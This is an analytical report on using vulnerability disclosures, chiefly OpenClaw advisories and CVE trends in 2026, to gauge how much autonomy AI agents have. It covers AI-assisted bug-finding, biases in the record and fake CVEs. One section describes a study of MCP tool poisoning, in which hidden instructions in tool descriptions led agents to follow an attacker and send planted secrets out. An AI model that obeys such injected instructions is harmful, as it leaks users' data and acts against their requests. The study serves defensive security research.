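AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) shows only five OpenClaw CVEs on 15 February, when the first wave of 73 advisories was almost over. For later dates, the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) lists each CVE with its publication date. Gooding credits the tracker to Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who built it with OpenClaw.

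| Date in 2026 | Advisories in OpenClaw's repository | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 16 February | 73 | 5 |
| 28 February | 223 | 35 |
| 10 to 11 March | 255 | 81 |

The rate of disclosure in the repository fell by about three-quarters between late February and early March, from 12.5 a day to 3.2, while the rate in the CVE list nearly doubled, from 2.3 a day to 4.2. A forecaster would have concluded that the surge was ending or speeding up depending on which source they used. The CVE pattern came mostly from batches, with 23 of the 81 CVEs appearing on 19 February and 46 on 5 March.

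Readers could also get other totals from the same tracker. It showed 158 advisories on 11 March, although the repository had 255 the day before. The heading above its CVE table gives the number of CVEs as 11, but the table has 81 rows. Severity also differed by database, with no critical flaws among the 158 advisories and seven among the CVEs.

Errors like these can spread. Li and colleagues, citing public trackers, report "100+" advisories and "10+" CVEs by April, far below the real totals. They also say disclosure peaked between 18 and 21 March, when one tracker added nine entries, but the repository had averaged more than nine a day in late February.

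*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected 358 user reports labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's repository and kept 180 after a manual check.

OpenClaw distorts a small series much more than a large one. Its 629 reviewed advisories are 6% of the 10,492 that Segal and colleagues found for 2026. That database would have grown steeply without OpenClaw, since the remaining 9,863 advisories are still more than twice the number for any full year from 2023 to 2025. The Cisco Talos count for the first half of 2026 is much smaller, and OpenClaw's 536 records make up 54% of the total when they are included. With them, the series mostly tracks OpenClaw rather than AI agents in general.

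### Early sign or famous target?

The burst of advisories might have been an early sign that people wanted agents with wide access to their computers and messages. It might also have happened because OpenClaw was famous, which led people to audit it.

The timing suggests that the advisories came more from the audit than from growth in the agent's access. Clawdbot could run commands from the start, but no advisories were published in its first 68 days. The first appeared two days after the final change of name, as the project went viral, and *A Security Analysis* describes the first 73 as a coordinated audit. Li and colleagues report that new features, including the skill system, arrived with the new name, so access also grew. But much of the faulty code was older. Nine of the 81 CVE titles give the first affected version, and none of those versions is later than 2026.1.29, whose number matches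 the day of the renaming. Flaws in the Matrix messaging plugin and the Chrome extension go back to a version from mid-January.

The total number of advisories is not strong evidence of access either. TensorFlow, the framework that Google audited in 2021, has the second-highest number of reviewed advisories, at 421. Intense searching can evidently produce hundreds of disclosures even in software that takes no actions for its users.

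Fame does not explain what the researchers found, though. Zhang and colleagues could recover usable code for 446 of the 602 advisories, and the most common weakness was a failure to enforce authorisation, with 77 cases. Missing authorisation checks are serious in a program that can read private files and run commands. The most severe CVE in the tracker, which scored 9.9, let commands run without the required approval. The advisories are good evidence that OpenClaw was highly privileged, but anyone could have learned that from its features on the day of release.

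The advisories came too late to signal demand for OpenClaw itself. The project had gained 60,000 stars by 2 February, when the CVE list had two entries. The advisories could still have been an early sign of other products. OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent have since built similar background agents into their consumer platforms, according to ClawBeat's summary of the blog post. But the star count was a less ambiguous sign of the same trend, and it was available weeks earlier.

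### The second half of 2026

If researchers looked for flaws in OpenClaw because it was famous, disclosures should have slowed as public attention moved elsewhere, and the CVE list suggests that they did. vuln.today's *Openclaw* page lists 695 CVEs, the latest dated 30 September. Subtracting Cisco Talos's 536 for the first half leaves about 159 for the third quarter, or 1.7 a day, compared with roughly 4 a day between mid-March and June. The two sources may define the product differently, and vuln.today includes the skill marketplace and a separate Windows program, so the true slowdown could be larger. If the August report of 4.7 million weekly downloads is roughly right, disclosures did not slow because people had abandoned the agent.

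ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a further organised search for flaws, an AI-assisted review by the security company Trail of Bits under an OpenAI programme. The review confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. Five days after that summary, on 26 September, at least 20 OpenClaw CVEs rated high appeared. Since the audit had rated only two flaws that severe, most of these CVEs either came from elsewhere or were audit findings that someone had rescored. They describe flaws already fixed in versions 2026.7.1 and 2026.8.1, so the September spike was another batch of records published after the fixes.

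The project also limited what it counts as a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026), from July, refers to a "trusted-operator model" in which authenticated operators, installed plugins and intentional local commands remain trusted unless they cross a separate security boundary. Under this model, OpenClaw fully trusts people who connect with a shared password, so several of the September records exclude them. As with approval prompts, there are fewer flaws to report when there are fewer controls.

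The agent's access meanwhile changed in ways that the totals don't show. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports changes to its automations, plugins and collaboration features. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), summarising The Register, reports that the release included a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. That default matters more for autonomy than the number of flaws. The later blog post conflicts with ClawBeat's account, describing version 2.0 as having abandoned uncontained commands.

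A few individual records are more informative than the totals. One CVE concerns a Google Meet feature that could run commands on a connected computer without the usual approval. It affects versions 2026.5.1 to 2026.7.0, which suggests that the flaw was introduced in code added around May. Disclosures like this are useful for the indicator because they link a flaw to recently added access and a missing approval. But the CVE appeared on 26 September, almost five months after the first affected version, and a forecaster could have learned of the feature from the release notes in May.

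## How much of the rise comes from better bug-finding?

OpenClaw's count grew largely because many people examined one famous product. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding security flaws in any kind of code, and almost all software came under similar scrutiny. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Searching on that scale would raise the number of flaws found in agents even if nobody gave an agent any new access.

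### How far the totals rose

Epoch AI counts 4,275 new CVEs in January 2026 and 17,004 in October, about four times as many. The increase is also about fourfold when measured from October 2025, which had 4,235.

At first the rise was steepest among large suppliers. A separate analysis by Epoch AI (2026) covers only high and critical CVEs from 17 major vendors, such as Microsoft and Apple, and four open-source projects. Before April 2026, the most these 21 organisations had published in a month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, five times the old record. Across all organisations, July's total for the same severities was less than double the earlier record.

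Epoch AI cautions that the dates in these figures show when a CVE appeared, not when someone found the flaw. Reporting habits also vary, and Linux inflated the 2024 and 2025 totals when it began assigning CVEs to thousands of routine fixes. Later revisions raised the old record for the 21 organisations from about 440 to 490. Epoch AI also thinks that part of the spike may reflect more interest in looking for bugs, as well as better tools for finding them.

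Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks. The news reports *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) and *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) give its monthly totals.

| Month in 2026 | Epoch AI | Google |
|---|---|---|
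| January | 4,275 | 5,045 |
| July | 9,757 | 10,477 |
| August | 12,252 | 10,740 |
| Growth, January to August | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |

Google's and Epoch AI's counts seem to differ more in timing than in volume. Google found that attackers had exploited 141 flaws, about one in 431 of those disclosed, which implies a total of roughly 60,800 for the eight months. Epoch AI's total is 56,913, only 6% lower. A likely explanation is that Google dates a flaw by its first public notice, whereas Epoch AI uses the date of the CVE. If a flaw was announced in January and received its CVE in March, Google would then count it in January and Epoch AI in March. Google's August count would also be too low, because some flaws announced that month had no CVE when Google published in September. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who took agent flaws from one source and the overall total from the other could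 create or hide a trend.

### How much of the increase AI explains

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave partners such as Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation early access to the model so they could find flaws in their own software. That date is a poor dividing line for a before-and-after comparison because Anthropic and its partners had already used the model, and Mozilla had been searching its Firefox browser with advanced models since February. Firefox security fixes rose from 61 in February to 76 in March and 423 in April (Cyber Daily, 2026). The effect on the whole CVE list came later. Epoch AI's total fell slightly from March to April, then rose every month until October.

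Lbath and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure the change, using more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade. They counted 39,638 records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Their monthly figures for January and October 2026 are within 1% of Epoch AI's. Disclosures rose for every type of flaw and at about two-thirds of the largest CVE numbering authorities. But six of those authorities, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, accounted for two-thirds of the increase.

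Only 2,558 records list an AI system as the finder, 268 from 2025 and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026. Even if all 2,290 flaws would have gone unfound without AI, they make up less than 5% of the 50,111 extra records. These counts are minimums, because most records don't list a tool. Credits can also be ambiguous. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes a researcher who found a flaw in ActiveMQ, a messaging program, and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human".

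The earlier trend gives a rough maximum for the share of the rise that comes from better bug-finding. By Epoch AI's figures, the January-to-October total grew by 22% between 2024 and 2025. The same growth in 2026 would have produced about 47,900 CVEs, but the actual number was 88,841. The old trend therefore explains about a sixth of the increase. The other five-sixths came from AI tools and everything else that changed, including publicity, new finders and numbering authorities that worked through their backlogs. Better bug-finding could account for between about 4% and 83% of the rise.

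Several of Lbath and colleagues' other results suggest that the true figure is well above the minimum:

- **Age of code:** From July to October 2026, finders reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. People had missed these flaws for a decade, so new code cannot explain them. However, outside the Linux kernel the researchers could date only 2% to 3% of flaws.
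- **Who published:** Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier. In no year from 2019 to 2025 had that number grown more than 1.3 times. Records from third parties, such as bug bounty companies, rose 1.6 times. Vendors always had access to their own code, so a better way to search it is a natural explanation.
- **Who searched:** The number of distinct finders named in the records rose from 3,987 to 10,326. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025.

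Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* is more sceptical. It dates an earlier acceleration in CVEs to October 2022, before AI tools could have caused it, and finds that only 24 of the 100 most prolific numbering authorities had recently sped up. The analysis predates the autumn of 2026, when the monthly totals rose most, but its findings are a reason not to treat the whole increase as one event with one cause.

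Lbath and colleagues found that the share of scored records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026. The rise remained when they compared the same numbering authorities and the same types of flaw. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the distortion by counting only serious flaws. In Epoch AI's data, the number of high and critical CVEs rose 4.2-fold between January and October, slightly more than the total.

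The mix of flaw types may shift for the same reason. Google found that half of the flaws it attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. According to Markovic, Google thinks this largely reflects where research programmes point their AI tools, such as at infrastructure and sensitive privilege boundaries. Lbath and colleagues found that AI-credited records had about the same share of high and critical flaws as other records from the same numbering authorities, which fits that explanation. If researchers aim these tools at agents' most powerful functions, the share of agent flaws that involve dangerous access will grow even if the access itself does not.

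### Dividing by the total

A simple correction compares growth in agent flaws with growth in all CVEs:

corrected growth = growth in agent flaws ÷ growth in all CVEs

Suppose the count for a hypothetical category of agent flaws doubled from 50 in January to 100 in October. All CVEs rose 3.98 times over the same period, so the corrected growth is 2 ÷ 3.98, or 0.50. The 100 flaws in October are equivalent to about 25 at January's rate of discovery. A chart of the raw counts would show the category doubling, although its share of all CVEs fell from 1.17% to 0.59%.

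The correction assumes that the chance of finding a flaw grew as much for agents as for other software. The invented cases below use the earlier three-factor model, keep the chance of publication constant, and assume that the rest of the CVE list grew fourfold because of better searching alone:

| Change in agents' reachable flaws | Change in chance of discovery | Agent flaws, January to October | Agents' share of all CVEs |
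|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 4 times | 50 to 100 | Halved |
| None | 2 times | 50 to 100 | Halved |
| Rose by half | 1.33 times | 50 to 100 | Halved |
| None | 6 times | 50 to 300 | Rose by half |

The correction gives the right answer only in the first row. In the third row, agents have 50% more reachable flaws, perhaps because of new access, but their share of disclosures falls because AI tools searched other software more thoroughly. In the last row, agents appear to have gained access, but researchers only examined them more closely.

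Errors could run in both directions. Glasswing gave early access mainly to makers of operating systems, browsers and other established products, so many small agent projects were probably searched less thoroughly at first. But agents are popular targets, and much of their code is public, so outsiders can easily scan it.

Agent code is also newer. A product released in 2025 has no ten-year-old flaws of its own, although it may have inherited some from older components. Part of the growth in all CVEs therefore comes from a reserve of old flaws that agents lack. The effect of the oldest flaws seems modest. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of flaws at least ten years old rose by 6 to 9 percentage points among records with a known age. If that share rose from 20% to 28%, newer flaws would have grown 3.6 times instead of 4, and the invented agent category would have lost 44% of its share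 instead of 50%. Flaws between two and ten years old would add to the difference.

Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, over 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. The monthly average rose about fourfold, from fewer than 48 in 2025 to more than 187 in 2026. The monthly average for all CVEs in Epoch AI's data rose only 1.8-fold between the same periods, so AI software's share of CVEs roughly doubled, from about 1.2% to about 2.6%. OpenClaw may explain part of this increase. Without the 536 records that Cisco Talos found for it in the first half of 2026, that year's share would be about 1.7%, still higher than in 2025.

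The category includes more than agents. Mascellino reports that 782 of the 2026 flaws were in agent orchestration frameworks, which developers use to build agents, and 212 were in software that runs models. Flaws in AI software do appear to have increased faster than flaws in general. We would need a closer comparison group than the whole CVE list to tell whether this is because the software had more access, because there was more of it, or because researchers searched it harder.

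### Comparing agents with similar software

A better control group would be products similar to agents in age, size, popularity and programming language that do not let a model act. If flaws in the agents tripled while flaws in the control group rose 2.5 times, the corrected growth would be 1.2 times. The control group should also use the same numbering authorities, because the rise has varied widely among them.

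GitHub assigns CVEs for Claude Code and many other open-source projects. Garrity found that its CVE output in the first months of 2026 was 476% higher than a year earlier, or 5.8 times as large. No single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume, and no project for more than about 7%, so one prolific auditor cannot explain the increase. Epoch AI's total for all CVEs rose by only 36% for January to May. If agent flaws published through GitHub had tripled over that period, their share of all CVEs would have more than doubled, but their share of GitHub's CVEs would have fallen by almost half.

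This casts doubt on the apparent doubling of AI software's share. Disclosures for AI software grew fourfold, well above the average for all software but less than disclosures made through GitHub, although the periods differ. If most flaws in AI software are disclosed through GitHub, the share should be measured against GitHub's disclosures rather than the whole CVE list, and it could be falling.

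A single well-known product makes a poor control. Firefox fixed nearly seven times as many security flaws in April as in February, but it is an old, large browser whose developers had early access to Mythos Preview. Good matches will also get harder to find as ordinary developer tools add their own agents. A product should leave the control group on the date it adds an agent, or its new access will affect both sides of the comparison.

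### Using finder credits

Without the flaws credited to AI systems, the January-to-October total would still have risen about 2.2 times, compared with 2.3 times when they are included. Markovic notes that CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery, and that cloud providers often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE.

Dividing by the number of finders is a little more informative. Lbath and colleagues counted 2.6 times as many distinct finders in 2026, but only 2.1 times as many records that named one, so the average finder had fewer credited records. If the records in an agent category had only doubled, the number per finder would have fallen by 23%. However, only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and a finder may be a student who reported one bug or a company that ran thousands of AI searches. The number of new finders of agent flaws is still worth tracking, because a sudden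 increase suggests that more people are searching.

### Counting only exploited flaws

A forecaster could instead count the flaws that attackers use, because attackers may ignore most of what AI tools find. Some evidence supports this. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports that the insurer Beazley's security arm found a 36% rise in disclosures in the second quarter of 2026 and a 10% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports a similar gap from VulnCheck, with CVEs up 45% in half a year and known exploited flaws up 10%.

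Google's figures are less reassuring. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. That is a rise of about 70%, close to the 79% rise in Epoch AI's monthly average for all CVEs. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into attacks more quickly, which would mean that AI inflates the count of exploited flaws too.

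Exploited flaws are also too few for a monthly series on agents. VulnCheck identified 28 in AI systems of all kinds, and Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful of AI-related flaws. Attackers tend to choose software that many people already use. The median time between a CVE's publication and its exploited status was 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web. Exploited flaws are therefore more likely to confirm that people have adopted an agent than to give early warning of its adoption.

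### Holding the search constant

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by repeating the same search. They might choose 100 agents, run one tool on each with a fixed budget every quarter, and have people check the results. A rise in confirmed flaws would then reflect changes in the agents' code rather than in the ability to search it. Project Zero's output rose enormously in targets it had already examined, which shows why the tool has to stay the same.

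The same tool could search old releases, which would give a series back to 2025 without years of waiting. The researchers would need a model they could preserve unchanged, such as one with downloadable weights. They would also need to exclude flaws that might be in its training data, because the model could recall those instead of finding them. Zha and colleagues' scan of MCP servers shows that a wide search is practical, though checking every report by hand would take far more work.

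If vendors begin using similar tools before each release, they will remove the flaws that a fixed search can find, and the count could fall while agents' access grows. The researchers could check for this by running a newer tool on a sample of the same code.

Such a test also avoids the delays and backlogs that affect the public record. Maintainers had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by early November, according to Lbath and colleagues' figures, so thousands of findings from past searches could still become public. Project Zero now publishes flaws 90 days after it reports them, but Silvanovich says the limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. If each new limit applies to flaws reported from that date, flaws reported under the old and new rules will come out together for about a month, in April 2027 and again in early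 2028. Disclosures would then jump even if the team found flaws at a constant rate.

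## Which agent flaws are missing from the record or wrongly in it?

Search effort determines how many flaws people find, but the public record omits some real flaws and includes some that do not exist. Drawing on their work maintaining two large vulnerability databases, Christey and Martin (2013) divide such errors into four kinds in *Buying Into the Bias*. Selection bias arises because researchers choose which software to examine and databases choose which sources to monitor. Publication bias arises because people release only part of what they find. Abstraction bias arises because databases count flaws differently, so one may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives them ten. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and describing a flaw, such as exaggerating its severity.

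One researcher can raise or lower the number of reported flaws. In August 2008, a researcher with a simple but effective method caused a spike in reports of one type of flaw. Another, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping them private to give a new business an advantage. Someone who saw only the totals could have concluded that the first type of flaw was becoming more common and that industrial control systems were becoming more secure.

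A bias in the record matters to a forecast if it changes over time or hides flaws in autonomous agents more than in supervised ones. A steady bias does little harm. If half of all agent flaws went unpublished every year, the count would be too low but its trend would be right.

### What the databases leave out

GitHub's reviewed advisories cover only packages from the software ecosystems it supports, such as npm for JavaScript, but maintainers of other projects can also request CVEs from GitHub. In 2025, for the first time, most of the CVEs GitHub issued (1,480 of 2,903) went to those other projects, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. A count of reviewed advisories could therefore miss flaws in an agent that people install as a desktop app.

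Low-severity flaws are also probably under-reported, because researchers and maintainers often don't think they are worth reporting. Some of them would be useful evidence about access. For example, Claude Code's failure to enforce a user's rule against opening a file had a severity score of only 2.3.

### Hosted and private agents

When an agent runs on the vendor's own computers, the vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once, without them installing anything. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, forbid numbering authorities from basing a decision solely on whether a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. Records that cover only hosted products must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". But the rules recommend a CVE only for a flaw that is public or that someone expects to publish. They recommend publication if the flaw could cause significant harm or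 if other people need to act or assess their risk. A vendor can decide that a flaw it has already fixed meets neither of these conditions.

OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its servers. It also excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations and anything it finds through its standard internal security work. Microsoft, by contrast, published a CVE for EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted service. A difference in CVE counts between the two companies' hosted agents would therefore reflect disclosure policy more than the agents themselves.

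A vendor can also pay for a flaw without adding it to the record. OpenAI's bounty payments depend on its programme's rules, not on a CVE, so a researcher could earn a reward for a serious server flaw that never becomes public. The CVE Program's August revision may make more such flaws public. A numbering authority must now offer a way to request a CVE without terms that would obstruct the CVE's assignment or publication. If it doesn't, it loses its first claim to the flaw. If vendors had been using such terms, the new rule could raise the CVE count even if agents stayed the same.

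Flaws that vendors find themselves may be a growing gap in the record. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a flaw internally, then hear about the same flaw from an outsider months later. If no outsider had found it, a policy like OpenAI's would have kept the flaw off the CVE list. Other vendors do publish their own findings, and such records nearly tripled in 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues' figures. The size of the gap therefore depends on which companies make the agents.

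Flaws in agents that a company builds for its own staff are usually missing from the record, because the CVE Program's rules advise against assigning CVEs to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A flaw in a public component of such an agent can still receive a CVE, but a flaw in the company's own code, or in how it connected the components, normally will not.

### Prompt injection that vendors decline to fix

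*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) studied a form of prompt injection in which a malicious MCP server gives the model hidden instructions, most often in a tool's description. The researchers combined 12 ways of building an agent (11 frameworks and OpenAI's API used directly) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. In each test, the user asked for something harmless, and the researchers checked whether the agent followed the attacker's instructions instead.

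The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that produced a verdict, or 22.9%, under a broad definition of success. In 255 cases the researchers confirmed that a planted secret had reached their server, and in another 487 the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. In the other 1,371 the agent made a call that served the attacker, but the researchers had no independent confirmation that it contacted the server. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Success depended far more on the model than on the framework, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

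Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, and all five were unsuccessful:

| Product | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Authenticity of tool data | The library is supposed to pass on information exactly as it arrives |
| LangChain | Missing checks on tool inputs | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft AutoGen | Changes to a tool's definition | The attacker must already control a server that the documentation treats as trusted |
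| MCP development kit | Tools that change after the user has accepted them | The program that connects to the server should review tool calls |
| Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other service |

These reasons are partly convincing. Someone who installs a malicious program can't usually blame the operating system, and Microsoft treats a malicious MCP server in much the same way. Shaikh and Montaruli reply that people install these servers from public registries and shared configuration files, often without checking them carefully enough to justify that trust. Haystack's maker did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

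Five reports from one team cannot establish how often vendors reject reports of prompt injection. Vendors also sometimes reconsider a first refusal, as Anthropic did when it reopened Cyata's report on the Git server. But the rejections show that a reproducible weakness can affect many products without appearing in the record.

Part of the difficulty is that each maker can say a flaw belongs to another part of the system. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against issuing CVEs for models. LangChain's developers consider their framework the wrong place for validation, and OpenAI's CVE policy excludes unsafe model behaviour. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a draft playbook on when prompt injection and other AI flaws should receive CVEs. If numbering authorities adopted common guidance, they could start accepting reports they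 had previously turned away, causing a jump in disclosures.

The existing rules can produce very different CVE counts for similar flaws. If developers can use a shared specification securely, each product that uses it insecurely should get its own CVE. Otherwise, all the products share one. The finding that 11 frameworks pass on unchecked tool descriptions could therefore produce 11 CVEs or one, though it currently has none. The rules also advise against a CVE when an attacker merely gets past a defence that is "inherently imperfect", and a numbering authority could reasonably decide that this describes a filter for malicious instructions.

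### Flaws that do not exist

In late July 2026 a new GitHub account published a batch of advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slops* (Berger, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 advisories from the account and concluded that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug but included unverified details.

Berger describes six of the SQLite entries, which had severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8. Some cited functions that did not exist in the supposedly affected version, and one cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. JFrog also ran the supplied test cases on official releases, and none caused a crash. The evidence that an AI wrote the advisories is weaker, since it includes the result of an AI-text detector, but the reported flaws are false whether or not an AI wrote them.

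The false records did not last long. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, reports that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, confirmed on 4 August that the false CVEs were gone and said MITRE had never contacted the project. The current rules recommend trying to notify the vendor, but an authority of last resort, which is one of MITRE's roles, may skip this step when it is short of resources. Coopersmith explains that most authorities that assign CVEs for other people's code trust the requester to have checked the facts.

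The 54 SQLite records did not concern agent flaws, but a similar batch could badly distort a time series of agent flaws. Fifty-four records are only about 0.6% of the 9,757 CVEs that Epoch AI counts for July 2026, but they would equal more than half of the 95 MCP flaws that Girnus and colleagues counted for all of 2025. Analysts noticed the SQLite batch within days, but false reports about an obscure MCP server might go unnoticed for much longer.

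False reports can also reduce the count. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. According to The Stack, the bounty led to about 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000. The founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended it in January 2026 because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up too much time. A participant in Hipp's discussion notes that curl has been its own CVE numbering authority since 2024, so its maintainers could stop such reports before they became CVEs. The danger was that maintainers would miss real flaws among the false reports, or that researchers would stop looking once the bounty ended.

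That does not seem to have happened at curl. Stenberg reports that from about March 2026, a large number of good submissions replaced the poor ones. Participants at the CVE Program's forum gave a more mixed account. Many still complained of duplicates and false positives, and several said that incorrect reports now look professional.

Even a real flaw may have an inflated score. SQLite's developers complain that some researchers' rewards depend on the number and severity of their CVEs. At the forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can exaggerate severity when researchers ask them for a score without making them work through the criteria. Christey and Martin similarly reported in 2013 that analysts often assumed the worst when a report was vague. A short notice about an agent could therefore receive a high score because nobody knows what the agent could reach.

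### Changes in the rules

Linux began assigning CVEs to routine fixes in large numbers after becoming a numbering authority in February 2024. The monthly total for all software in Epoch AI's data rose from 2,779 that February to 4,991 in May, then fell to 3,075 in June. Linux was not the only cause, but the episode shows how much one organisation's policy can affect the total. If an agent vendor started assigning a CVE to every security-related fix, its count could multiply without any change in its product. OpenAI's narrow policy lowers its count.

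The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVEs to flaws they find in other organisations' software. This could speed up publication, but the additional records would more often describe flaws that agents found than flaws in agents.

Database staff can change a trend by changing which entries they review or how they classify them. GitHub reviewed 4,101 advisories in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024, because it had nearly run out of old entries and reviewed 367 of them instead of 2,093. Reviews of newly reported flaws rose by 19%. Incorrect authorisation, a flaw type that might seem a good sign of growing access, rose nine places in GitHub's ranking, largely because staff had moved entries out of two broader categories.

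The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) made a larger change on 15 April 2026. Its staff had traditionally added details such as severity scores, weakness types and standard product names to CVE records. According to AlgeriaTech News, they now prioritise flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software used by the federal government, and "critical software", which includes products with elevated privileges or access to sensitive data. Other flaws are still listed but may wait indefinitely for analysis. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the staff no longer routinely provide a second severity score and have moved most unanalysed entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

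The total number of CVEs is unaffected, but a search that relies on the NVD's product names or weakness types will find fewer agent flaws after April 2026 than it would have before. The NVD's priorities for which records to describe fully may also favour powerful agents, because elevated privileges help a product qualify as critical. A reader of the fully described records could then conclude that agents had gained access, when the database's staff had only stopped describing the less powerful ones.

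### Are the most autonomous agents the least visible?

The most damaging bias would be one that hid agents because they were autonomous. Disclosures might then fall as people handed over more control.

The CVE rules let numbering authorities excuse an insecure default that is consistently well documented and widely known. A vendor that ships an agent with approval prompts turned off might therefore have a reportable flaw today and an accepted feature in two years, once people expect agents to work that way. Similarly, the MCP development kit rejection relies on the connecting program to review tool calls, possibly by asking the user. If users switch that review off, the protection disappears, but the report remains rejected.

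Long unsupervised tasks also suit agents hosted on a vendor's servers, which can keep working after the user closes a laptop. In-house agents may have broad access to company systems. The public record covers both groups poorly, although an agent is not autonomous just because it is hosted or private.

OpenClaw is a strong counterexample, because it can act with little supervision and still has a record number of reviewed advisories. Its code is public, so anyone can examine it. Whether an agent's flaws are recorded seems to depend mainly on who can inspect it and whether its maker publishes them, so the bias could change direction as autonomous agents move from open-source projects to hosted services.

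In an invented example, 100 agent products each have one flaw that somebody finds during the year. Eighty products run on customers' computers and ask for approval, and half of their flaws become public. Twenty run unsupervised on vendors' servers, and a tenth of their flaws become public. The record gains 42 entries (40 + 2). If 50 of the supervised products then become unsupervised hosted services, and all 100 products again have one such flaw each, the record gains only 22 entries (15 + 7). Disclosures fall by almost half while the number of unsupervised products rises from 20 to 70.

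To find out whether real publication rates differ this much, researchers would need vendors to report how many flaws they confirmed in each agent and how many they published. Vendors could release those totals without describing any flaw. Several of the other biases are easier to correct:

| Bias | Effect on the count of agent flaws | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Databases cover only some software | Too low for agents outside supported ecosystems | Combine vendors' advisories with the CVE list and remove duplicates |
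| Vendors fix hosted agents without a CVE | Too low | Track tagged hosted-service records separately and ask vendors for totals |
| Bounties and internal searches produce no public notice | Too low | Ask vendors for yearly numbers of confirmed flaws |
| Vendors reject prompt-injection reports | Too low | Keep a separate list of reproducible reports and their outcomes |
| Companies keep their own agents private | Too low | Use confidential surveys, since public records cannot fill the gap |
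| People submit invented flaws | Too high until someone rejects them | Recheck recent records after a month and remove rejected ones |
| False reports overwhelm maintainers | Possibly too low | Record when projects close bounties or restrict reports |
| Reporters exaggerate severity | Too many serious flaws | Have independent reviewers rescore a sample |
| One weakness affects many products | Too high or too low | Count underlying causes as well as CVEs |
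| Authorities and databases change their practices | Either direction | Mark the date of each change and show results by authority |
| Unsupervised agents are harder to inspect | Too low, and possibly falling as autonomy rises | Compare publication rates for agents with known levels of supervision |

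## How much autonomy do deployed agents have by direct measures?

A company that runs an agent can log how long the agent works between user messages and whether the user has turned off approval prompts. People outside the company can count the code changes that agents publish, scan the internet for tools that agents use, or compare vendors' documentation. A disclosure count would have to predict measures like these to be useful, and some of them are available sooner than disclosures.

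### How long Claude Code works alone

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so a forecast of longer turns could be right about only the most ambitious uses.

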